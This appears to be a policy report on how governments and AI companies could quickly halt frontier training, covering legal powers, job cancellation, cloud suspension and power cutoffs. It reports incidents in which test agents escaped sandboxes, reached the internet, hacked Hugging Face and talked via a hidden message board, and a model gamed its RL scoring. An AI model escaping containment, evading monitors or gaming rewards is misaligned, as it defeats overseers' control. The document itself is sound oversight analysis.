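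The allocation power comes closer to what a halt would require. Commerce Department regulations describe allocation orders that require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or that prohibit certain uses. An order assigning all of a developer's chips to serving customers would at least look like an allocation of facilities. It could go to the developer, the companies that own the chips it uses, or both.

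A court might still reject the use of allocation powers to order a halt. The same regulations reserve allocation mainly for shortages that priority orders can't solve, and a halt is not a response to a shortage. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had little chance to rule on how far it extends.

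The government would also have to show that a halt promotes the national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so this would be easier to show after an AI attack on hospitals or power plants than after a worrying test result. A halt order would go much further than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the DPA only to make companies report on their training and tests. The Mercatus Center argued that even that order exceeded the act's purpose.

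Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim vast economic power. Rozenshtein notes that the doctrine is less of a problem for the Defense Production Act than for many laws, since Congress wrote the act to let the executive direct private industry. The doctrine would probably be a serious problem for an order that used a procurement law to shut down research across an industry.

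A person who willfully violates the act faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The prison term would worry an executive more than the fine. The act also protects companies from claims for damages that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company with billions of dollars in contracts to supply training compute would want that protection before it cut off a customer.

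The act doesn't let the president seize a data center. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The other powers could expire soon too. A stopgap funding bill moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that he used the act on October 22 to support oil production.

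A separate bill described in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Defense Production Act by five years. Congress will probably renew the act, but Congress let it lapse from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, and the allocation power lapses as well.

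Section 708, a permanent part of the DPA, could make a voluntary halt legally safer for companies. It lets the government approve agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section during the pandemic, and took about three months to get from a public meeting in May 2020 to a finished agreement in August. Companies would therefore need to begin that work before an emergency.

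### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American economic sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from outside the United States. The president can then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Both steps can take effect the same day.

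The text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) plainly allows the president to forbid American cloud companies to sell computing power to a named foreign developer. The order would also cover the data centers those companies run abroad. This makes IEEPA the best American tool against a foreign developer that ignores a halt but rents computing power from American companies.

Using the act against an American developer would be harder to defend. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors, customers or suppliers as the foreign interest, and courts have often read "any interest" broadly. But if an American company's own model caused the alarm, the threat would not come mainly from abroad. The lawyers might instead base the emergency on the danger that foreign governments would steal or misuse the model. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision striking down the core of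 the emergency tariffs Trump imposed under the same act suggests that judges would examine this argument closely.

IEEPA also does not let the president restrict "informational materials," such as publications and films. According to Harvard Law Review, this exception arguably covers a model and its outputs, and the plaintiffs who sued over the June export order on June 23 make the same argument. The government would have a better answer to this objection if a halt stopped training but allowed inference, because stopping the computation that creates a model is less like restricting a publication than blocking access to a finished model is.

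### Emergency powers over communications and electricity

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims that the country is at war or under threat of war. In other national emergencies, his powers under the section mainly concern radio. A data center's network connections probably count as wire communication, but it would be much harder to argue that its chips do. Cutting the connections would interrupt a training run spread over several sites, but one inside a single building could continue.

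The energy secretary might try to halt training by cutting off data centers' electricity under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary order the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a power emergency. In January 2026 the Department of Energy used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers during a winter storm. But the section is about getting power to people who need it, so a court could well reject an order to disconnect a data center because of what its chips were computing.

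Section 215A of the same act covers attacks on the grid. If the president determines in writing that there is a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack, the energy secretary can order measures to protect the most important parts of the system. The orders can apply to users of that infrastructure as well as its owners. They expire after 15 days, but the secretary can renew them. This power could be useful if AI agents were attacking the grid from a known data center, but it would be much easier to justify using it to stop those agents than to stop every developer's training.

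### What Congress could add

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the bill in Congress that comes closest to allowing an emergency halt. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It would let the homeland security secretary issue an order after a "covered incident." Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer intending it. Before issuing the order, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

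The company would have to obey as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Violations would cost up to $20 million a day, which is less than a third of the roughly $66 million a day that a one-gigawatt data center might bring in.

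The bill lists stopping inference, ending users' access and shutting down a model, but does not mention training. The secretary could argue that the list is not exhaustive, because the bill says an order "may include" those actions. A company could answer that the bill concerns models it has already developed and that a half-trained model is not one of them. The incident must also have happened already, outside structured testing. OpenAI's July breach began when agents escaped from a test environment, so there could be a dispute over whether the law applied even in that case.

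These gaps would be easy to fill by adding a few lines that explicitly cover training and allow an order before anyone is hurt. Other bills are pending, including a FRONTIER AI Act and an incident-reporting bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Companies might accept such a power more readily than secret letters.

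A law requiring permission for each large training run would make a later halt faster still, because officials could stop new runs by withholding approval, without a new emergency order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs in advance and halt those that break the rules. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), however, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI.

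Congress can act in days when its leaders agree. President Biden asked it on November 28, 2022, to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the resulting law on December 2. After the 2008 financial crash, the bank rescue took 13 days from the Treasury's first draft to the president's signature. A short law halting frontier training could plausibly take 4 to 14 days after an event that alarmed both parties, but without such an event it could take years.

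### State laws

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, but neither law gives an official the power to stop a training run.

A governor's general emergency powers might reach further. In March 2020, California's governor ordered most of the state's residents to stay at home, effective immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a similar order could reach many of the people who control the largest training runs, although none of the five largest data centers is in the state.

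The companies would argue that one state can't regulate a national industry and that training a model is not the kind of emergency the legislature had in mind. The federal government might join them. The White House framework, which is only a proposal to Congress, says states should not be permitted to regulate AI development. A president generally cannot override state laws by executive order, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, so a state order could stand until a court or Congress acted.

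### How a court could suspend an American order

A company that objected to a Defense Production Act (DPA) order would probably obey it under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, while the judge prepares to hear arguments on a longer injunction.

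The judge would ask whether the company was likely to win, whether it faced harm that money could not repair, and what the public interest required. The company could argue that it was losing more of its lead each day. Saved checkpoints would weaken that argument, since the company could resume its run later. The judge might also hesitate to restart training that the president had called a danger to the country.

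Past cases suggest that a contested halt might last only one to three weeks before a court suspended it. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge blocked the order 21 days later, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, 55 days after the order. In 2020 the video app TikTok sued on September 18 over an IEEPA order that would have banned new downloads, and a judge suspended the ban nine days later. A judge also suspended the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling.

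If one company won an injunction against a halt order, the halt could end for the others too. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, that federal judges generally cannot block a government policy for people who have not sued, so the injunction would probably cover only the company that won it. But once that company resumed training, its rivals would have a strong reason to sue too. The government could reduce this risk by getting the leading companies to accept the order before issuing it.

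### Could Washington act at once?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require American companies to pace frontier development "today with essentially no further preparation and little setup time." The group's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. It expects this rule to be easy to enforce because it is simple.

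The group adds that Congress may need to approve some of its proposals, and might also need to approve an agency with the power to compel audits. It does not set out a legal basis for the pause. It mentions the DPA only in passing, as a possible way to control the supply of compute.

US companies would probably stop quickly. Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis, and OpenAI delayed a launch without receiving a letter. The president could sign an allocation order under the Defense Production Act within one to three days if government lawyers had a draft ready, and most companies would probably obey it at first.

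No existing statute clearly authorizes an order to stop training inside the United States. The export rules cover exports rather than domestic training, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign threat, and the communications and electricity powers were written for other emergencies. The Defense Production Act is the strongest candidate, but using it to order a halt would go well beyond anything courts have approved. A president who wanted a halt to last more than a few weeks should ask Congress for a law on the day the first order is signed.

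### China

China's government would face far fewer legal obstacles, although its AI rules were not written to halt training either. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that only develop models. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and safety supervision of AI but does not require developers to get a permit for training.

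Chinese authorities could also use other laws to halt training. The Cybersecurity Law lets them restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Emergency Response Law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse. In some kinds of emergency, they can also control electricity supplies. The Data Security Law allows a national security review of data processing, and its decision is final.

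Chinese officials would have to interpret some of these texts broadly to cover a dangerous training run, particularly if the danger first appeared in another country, but this would probably not delay them much. The State Council could issue a general order, or the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, could order each developer to stop. Either order would be binding once delivered, and could also apply to training that a Chinese company controls on rented machines abroad.

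Chinese regulators can restrict a company's operations within days. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021. On July 2, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of the company and stopped it from registering new users. On July 4, the agency ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi complied and said it would cooperate.

The Chinese state also controls the main power grids and telecommunications companies, so officials could order them to cut off a developer that refused to stop. In August 2022, Sichuan province gave many factories about a day's notice to stop work during a power shortage. Local governments can be slower to act against companies that bring them jobs and taxes, as they were with cryptocurrency mining, so some might not enforce an order from Beijing quickly.

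A Chinese developer could ask for administrative review or sue, but under the Administrative Litigation Law the order normally stays in force during a lawsuit. A court can suspend it only if obeying would cause irreparable damage and the suspension would not harm national or public interests. A company can demand a hearing if a regulator suspends its business as a punishment, but officials could avoid that delay by issuing the order as an emergency measure. A Chinese halt could therefore become binding within hours or, if several ministries had to agree, about two days.

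### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that make general-purpose models, but mainly over what they sell. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

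These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties of model providers. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was meant to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the enforcement powers.

The Commission would normally take several steps before restricting a model:

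1. Its AI Office asks the company for documents and information, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
2. If that isn't enough, or if there may be a risk to the whole EU, it consults the member states' AI board and evaluates the model itself. It can demand access to the source code.
3. It may hold talks with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.
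4. It gives the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

A restriction would probably take three to eight weeks even if the Commission hurried, and it would not stop training, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could threaten to withdraw a company's existing models unless the company stopped training new ones. But it would have to justify the withdrawal by a risk those existing models pose, and the company would have a good case in court.

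Article 122 of the EU's main treaty also lets the member states' governments adopt emergency economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in the European Parliament. In 2022 they used it to adopt a plan to cut gas consumption, 16 days after the Commission proposed it. The article fits a halt on training less naturally, because it concerns economic difficulties such as energy shortages. Individual member states could act faster under their own national security laws.

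A company can challenge an EU measure in the General Court. The measure stays in force unless the court's president suspends it, which requires an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. A delay caused by a suspension would have little effect on how soon 90 percent of training stopped worldwide, because the EU hosts so little AI compute.

### Other countries with large data centers

Britain has one of the clearest emergency laws. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or, in some cases, national security. The government could make these regulations within a day or two. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and courts can strike them down.

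In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, companies tied to the state are building the largest data centers. The rulers could order a halt by decree or by instructing the managers. Many of these data centers depend on American chips and American operators, so the US government could also restrict them through export licenses.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry order companies to stop violations, but the fines are small. The president can issue emergency orders with the force of law, but they lose effect if the National Assembly refuses to approve them. Japan's AI law has no penalties and relies on cooperation. Its government would probably ask companies to stop and then seek a new law if they refused.

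### How soon each order could bind

The times below are rough estimates. They start once leaders have decided to act and assume that they already have lawyers ready.

| Authority | Who acts | Fastest plausible time | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce secretary | 1 day | Training inside the country is not an export |
| US Defense Production Act | President or commerce secretary | 1–3 days | Courts have barely tested the allocation power, and the act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
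| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | 1–3 days | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| US communications and electricity powers | President or energy secretary | 1 day | They require a war threat or a power-system emergency |
| New US law | Congress and president | 4–14 days after a shared alarm | Companies could claim that it violates free speech |
| State emergency order | Governor | 1 day | It may interfere with interstate commerce |
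| Chinese emergency or cybersecurity order | State Council or internet regulator | Hours to 2 days | Very little, as courts rarely suspend such orders |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3–8 weeks | It does not cover development before a model is on the market |
| EU emergency regulation | Member states' governments | 2–3 weeks | The treaty article concerns economic difficulties |
| British emergency regulations | Government ministers | 1–2 days | They lapse after seven days without Parliament's approval |
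| Gulf decree or instruction | Rulers or state-linked owners | Hours to 2 days | It may conflict with contracts with American operators |
| South Korean emergency order | President | 1–2 days | The National Assembly can refuse approval |
| New Japanese law | Parliament | Several weeks | The existing AI law has no penalties |

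## Stopping training runs inside a company

Once a company agrees to stop or decides to obey an order to stop, its engineers have to end the jobs. They can end one large run in minutes, but finding everything else takes longer. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests behind the company's security breach within six hours of an alert. Ten days later they found a remaining copy of a model they meant to shut down.

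### Ending one run

Someone with the authority to stop a training run has to order it. An on-call engineer may be able to cancel a job but hesitate to stop a run that uses millions of dollars of computing a day. After the breach, OpenAI set out to specify which staff may pause or terminate a misbehaving model's activity.

The engineer then cancels the job in the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. By default, Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, give a canceled job 30 seconds to shut down before killing it. The engineer has to cancel the job rather than just kill its processes, because many training systems treat a crashed process as a hardware fault and restart it automatically.

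Developers have a lot of practice stopping and restarting training runs, and they could not finish a run if this were difficult. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, and only 47 of them were planned.

If there is time, the engineer saves a last checkpoint. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the checkpoint needs 14 bytes for each, which covers the weights and the running averages that the software uses to adjust them. The file is 14 terabytes, and a storage system that accepts 100 gigabytes per second can save it in a little over two minutes. Skipping this step doesn't lose much work either. If the software saves a checkpoint every two hours, an abrupt stop loses an hour of training on average.

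Canceling a training job frees its chips, and the scheduler may give them to the next job in the queue within seconds. To keep the chips out of training, engineers also have to block new training jobs or assign the chips to customers.

The slowest step is confirming that no copy of the run continues elsewhere. Staff have to check every cluster the company owns or rents and search the company's storage for checkpoints and other models built from them. In July OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

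### Why the rest of the work takes longer

A company has a few flagship training runs and many small ones. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since the company began counting in January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). To halt frontier training, someone has to decide which of these experiments count as frontier training. A halt to all capability work, meaning anything that helps make the next model better, would cover nearly all of them.

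Reinforcement learning (RL) adds more parts that a company must find to stop a training run. Each RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and a way of scoring the result. One group of chips may generate the attempts while another adjusts the model's weights, so stopping the second group can leave the first running. Engineers can also keep writing new environments on ordinary computers during a halt, which would make the next run more productive.

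Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard the company found it just to keep track of its environments. By the spring of 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. The freeze stopped changes to the environments, which is a much smaller step than stopping all the work that uses them.

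Companies also train models on synthetic data, which is text or code that another model has written. Generating this data is inference, so a cluster that does it looks much like one that serves customers. The company can tell them apart only if it has good records of who requested the output and where it went.

AI agents now do much of the research work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices. These agents write code, monitor training runs and start other agents. If an engineer cancels a run without telling the agent monitoring it, the agent might mistake this for a crash and restart the run. A company that wants to stop quickly should therefore revoke its agents' permission to launch jobs before cancelling any runs.

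Engineers can sometimes stop many training jobs at once by turning off a service the jobs depend on. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which gives models isolated computers to attempt tasks on. The company's computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Shutting down such a service would do little to stop pretraining, because a model that is only predicting text does not need these isolated computers.

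I think a cooperative developer could end its largest runs within an hour of being told to, and stop 90 percent of its frontier training compute within about a day. Reaching 99 percent would probably take one to two weeks, mostly because of forgotten jobs and disputes over what counts as frontier training.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

The July breach is the best-documented case of a developer having to stop its own models quickly. The agents responsible were taking a cybersecurity test, and most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in late August. The times below are in UTC.

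| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since July 8 access |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 11 days before |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet without permission | 0 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 8 days |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 11.5 days |
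| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 11.7 days |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks new launches of the test | 12 days |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work using the model family has stopped | 15 days |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model and models derived from it | 17 days |
| July 29 | Staff find one more checkpoint in use and shut it down | 21 days |

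Detection took 11.5 days, counting from July 8. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later and had blocked new ones by the next day. Cleanup took about nine more days. The checkpoint that staff found on July 29 had little traffic, so it probably accounted for little of the total computing. But the company had missed it despite searching hard, and six days before finding it, staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

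The delay is longer if measured from the earliest warnings. Around May 26, almost eight weeks before the July 19 alert, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert, which came a month later, to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that they let the test continue.

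OpenAI had yet another chance on July 5, when responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered.

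On June 27 the monitoring tool worked, but the people who investigated its alert made the wrong decision, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own checks, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed RL environments as false alarms. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### The 30-minute rule

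OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Under its rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

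If everything works, the activity should stop about an hour after the system notices it, compared with five and a half hours between alert and action on July 19. I think the new default matters more than the hours saved. In June the on-call staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required proof that nothing was wrong before they let it continue.

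The wording of OpenAI's rule still leaves the pause to staff, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as automatic. Staff have to pause only the suspicious activity, not the company's other training. The monitoring is mandatory for RL training and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. This excludes pretraining, where a model has no tools to misuse.

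An agreed threshold can speed up the decision too. In early August OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, for dangerous hacking ability. After several days of results, the company concluded one evening that it could not rule out a "critical" level, and it announced this the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its safety policy had already defined that level and, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), committed the company to pausing development when a model reached it. The staff therefore had to agree only on whether the evidence met the threshold.

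### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept running

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

Even RL on Astra did not stop completely. OpenAI's computing records for July 20 to August 6 include RL experiments on Astra-class models, although the company used most of the computing for these experiments to test its safety and security improvements. A strict halt would need a rule on whether to allow such tests, because they use the same chips and software as the training they are meant to make safer.

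The largest planned RL run was on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted it on August 28, 39 days after the shutdown of the container service. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. It reviewed the paused work job by job and gave priority to safety research when moving jobs to more secure systems.

The restrictions on Astra shifted computing to other models more than they reduced it. In the week after August 7, the number of chips assigned to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra's share of the RL chips in OpenAI's analysis fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

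A government that halted one named model could therefore leave a company's total training almost unchanged. This may be acceptable if the danger comes from that model alone. But if the aim is to stop progress at the frontier, moving the chips to a slightly different model would defeat much of the purpose. OpenAI concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses." An order to halt should cover the company's chips as well as its models, and state what the company may do with the chips during the halt.

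OpenAI seems to have paused again in the fall. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models. Since the large run had restarted in August, OpenAI must have stopped at least part of this work a second time.

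### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused only some of its work on unreleased models, less than some headlines implied. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks. It did not announce these pauses until August 31, in a post that also called for the industry to agree on a way to pace development.

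By then Anthropic had resumed both kinds of cybersecurity test and most of its RL training. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the software that monitors for escape attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work, but neither stopped (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Anthropic spent weeks building software that responds when a model in a test tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This stops a single task in seconds, while the rest of the run continues. To stop the whole run, a company would still have to cancel the job.

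In February, the company had already shown that it was willing to discard three days of training on Mythos Preview. Its staff noticed that the model, then in RL training, was learning to game the way its answers were scored, so they went back to a checkpoint from before this behavior began. After a halt, someone would have to control access to checkpoints like this one.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run required even less work, because the company had no jobs to cancel or checkpoints to secure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) nevertheless calls the delay a pause. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety.

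A halt would be faster if it came between a company's large training runs. Officials who can choose the date might wait a few weeks for a run to finish, but the company would then have a more capable model.

### The cost of idle chips

The cost of a short pause depends on the hourly price of chip time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month. If it had as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's Abilene site, it would hold about 124,000 H100-equivalents, each bringing in about $2.20 an hour.

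For 100,000 H100-equivalents that stand idle for two weeks:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 33.6 million chip-hours

33.6 million chip-hours × $2.20 = about $74 million

This figure is the rental value of the time. A company that owns its chips might prefer to count the value they lose while idle. An H100 that cost $30,000 and lasts four years (my assumption) loses about $290 of its value in two weeks, or $29 million for all 100,000. The company would also save most of the electricity.

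By either measure, a leading developer can afford it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and $74 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. A full halt would cost more, because developers have far more than 100,000 chips. If half of OpenAI's computing went to research and development, the company had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s doing that work at the end of 2025. Idling all of them for two weeks would cost roughly $640 million.

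These sums are probably too high for a halt that allows inference, because the company could use many of the chips to serve customers. OpenAI also kept most of its chips busy with other research in July and August. OpenAI's main expense may be the new monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference it covers. If 100,000 chips ran only monitored inference, the monitoring would need another 20,000 chips, and after ten weeks it would have used as much computing as would be wasted by idling the 100,000 chips for two weeks.

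Executives are likely to worry more about losing time to rivals. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-week delay would be a third as long.

### Companies that don't want to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to fix a problem that had embarrassed them. They chose which work to stop and decided when it was safe to resume. Their engineers had no reason to hide jobs from their managers. The speed of these pauses is therefore close to the best a government could expect, and it is weak evidence of how a company would behave under an order it opposed.

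Managers who wanted to keep training could do so in many ways without openly refusing to stop. They could describe an RL run as a safety test, or say that a customer had requested synthetic data. They could take weeks to compile a list of jobs, and leave a copy of the latest checkpoint with a foreign cloud company. A few employees might report this, but in a large company most would not know which jobs were still running.

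Outsiders found out late even about the voluntary pauses. Axios reported Altman's remark about a pause on July 30, but OpenAI did not explain what it had paused until August 18. Anthropic announced its pause after most of the paused training had restarted. In early August, a rival that wanted to know whether either company was still training would have had to rely on what that company said.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs pacing that is "predictable" and "verifiable." Outside auditors with access to the scheduler's records could at least check whether the declared jobs had ended. If a company refused to give them access or kept training anyway, the government would have to turn to the firms that supply its chips and electricity.

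## Cutting off cloud access and electricity

A government that wants to stop an unwilling developer can give orders to the developer's suppliers. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can switch them off, probably within hours. If the developer owns its chips, the government can have the electricity cut. Disconnecting a site from the grid often won't stop training immediately, because many data centers have backup generators and some of the largest AI sites have their own power plants.

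### Which developers rent their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had about 48 percent of the computing power of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, so cloud providers could stop close to half of it. The other three, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, mostly use their own chips. Google also runs one of the largest clouds, but ordering it to cut itself off would be the same as ordering it to stop training.

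Only a few companies would need to receive the orders. Oracle will own the hardware at five of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank will own it at the other two, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Cloud providers have mixed incentives to cooperate. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and all three would lose rental income by cutting off these developers. But Google and SpaceXAI also compete with Anthropic, so they might welcome an excuse to cut it off. An order that binds every provider at once would avoid uneven treatment and keep a developer from moving its checkpoints to a provider that was still operating.

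### What cloud contracts allow

Under the standard customer agreement that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, last updated in June 2026, the company normally has to give 30 days' notice to end a contract without cause. But it can suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose Amazon to liability. It can also end the contract at once "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities."

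Because these terms use the word "requests", AWS could drop a customer simply because an official asked it to, before lawyers had settled which statute applied. Customers would also have trouble recovering their losses, since the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services.

The same agreement gives AWS much less freedom to look at what a customer is doing. AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to run the service, obey the law or comply with a binding government order. An informal request could therefore be enough for AWS to cut a developer off, but not for it to search the developer's files for training runs.

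Suspending a developer's cloud account suits a halt better than terminating its contract. AWS normally leaves a former customer's data in place for 30 days after a contract ends, but it does not promise this when it terminates a contract at a government's request. A developer could lose checkpoints that took months of computing to produce, and that risk would make it fight the order harder.

A clause from Oracle's NetSuite business software agreements, reproduced by Law Insider, requires advance notice of a suspension where practicable and lets the customer access its data throughout. If an AI cloud contract had the same clause, a developer could copy its checkpoints to another country during the suspension. A halt order should therefore require the provider to preserve the data and block downloads of it.

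OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, and the suspension terms are mostly not public. They may well have longer notice periods than ordinary customers. A binding order would normally override those periods, but a request might not.

### How a provider disables an account

Suspending an account takes little work. Companies that resell Google Cloud services can suspend a customer from a web page or with a command from their own software, and Google Cloud emails the customer's billing administrators about the suspension.

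Google showed by accident how much one suspension can stop. On May 19, 2026, an automated action wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, explain that Railway temporarily lost everything it ran on Google's machines. These are the main times in Railway's own chronology:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
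| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:11 | Users cannot log in |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an emergency ticket |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account |
| 07:58 the next day | Railway's service is fully back |

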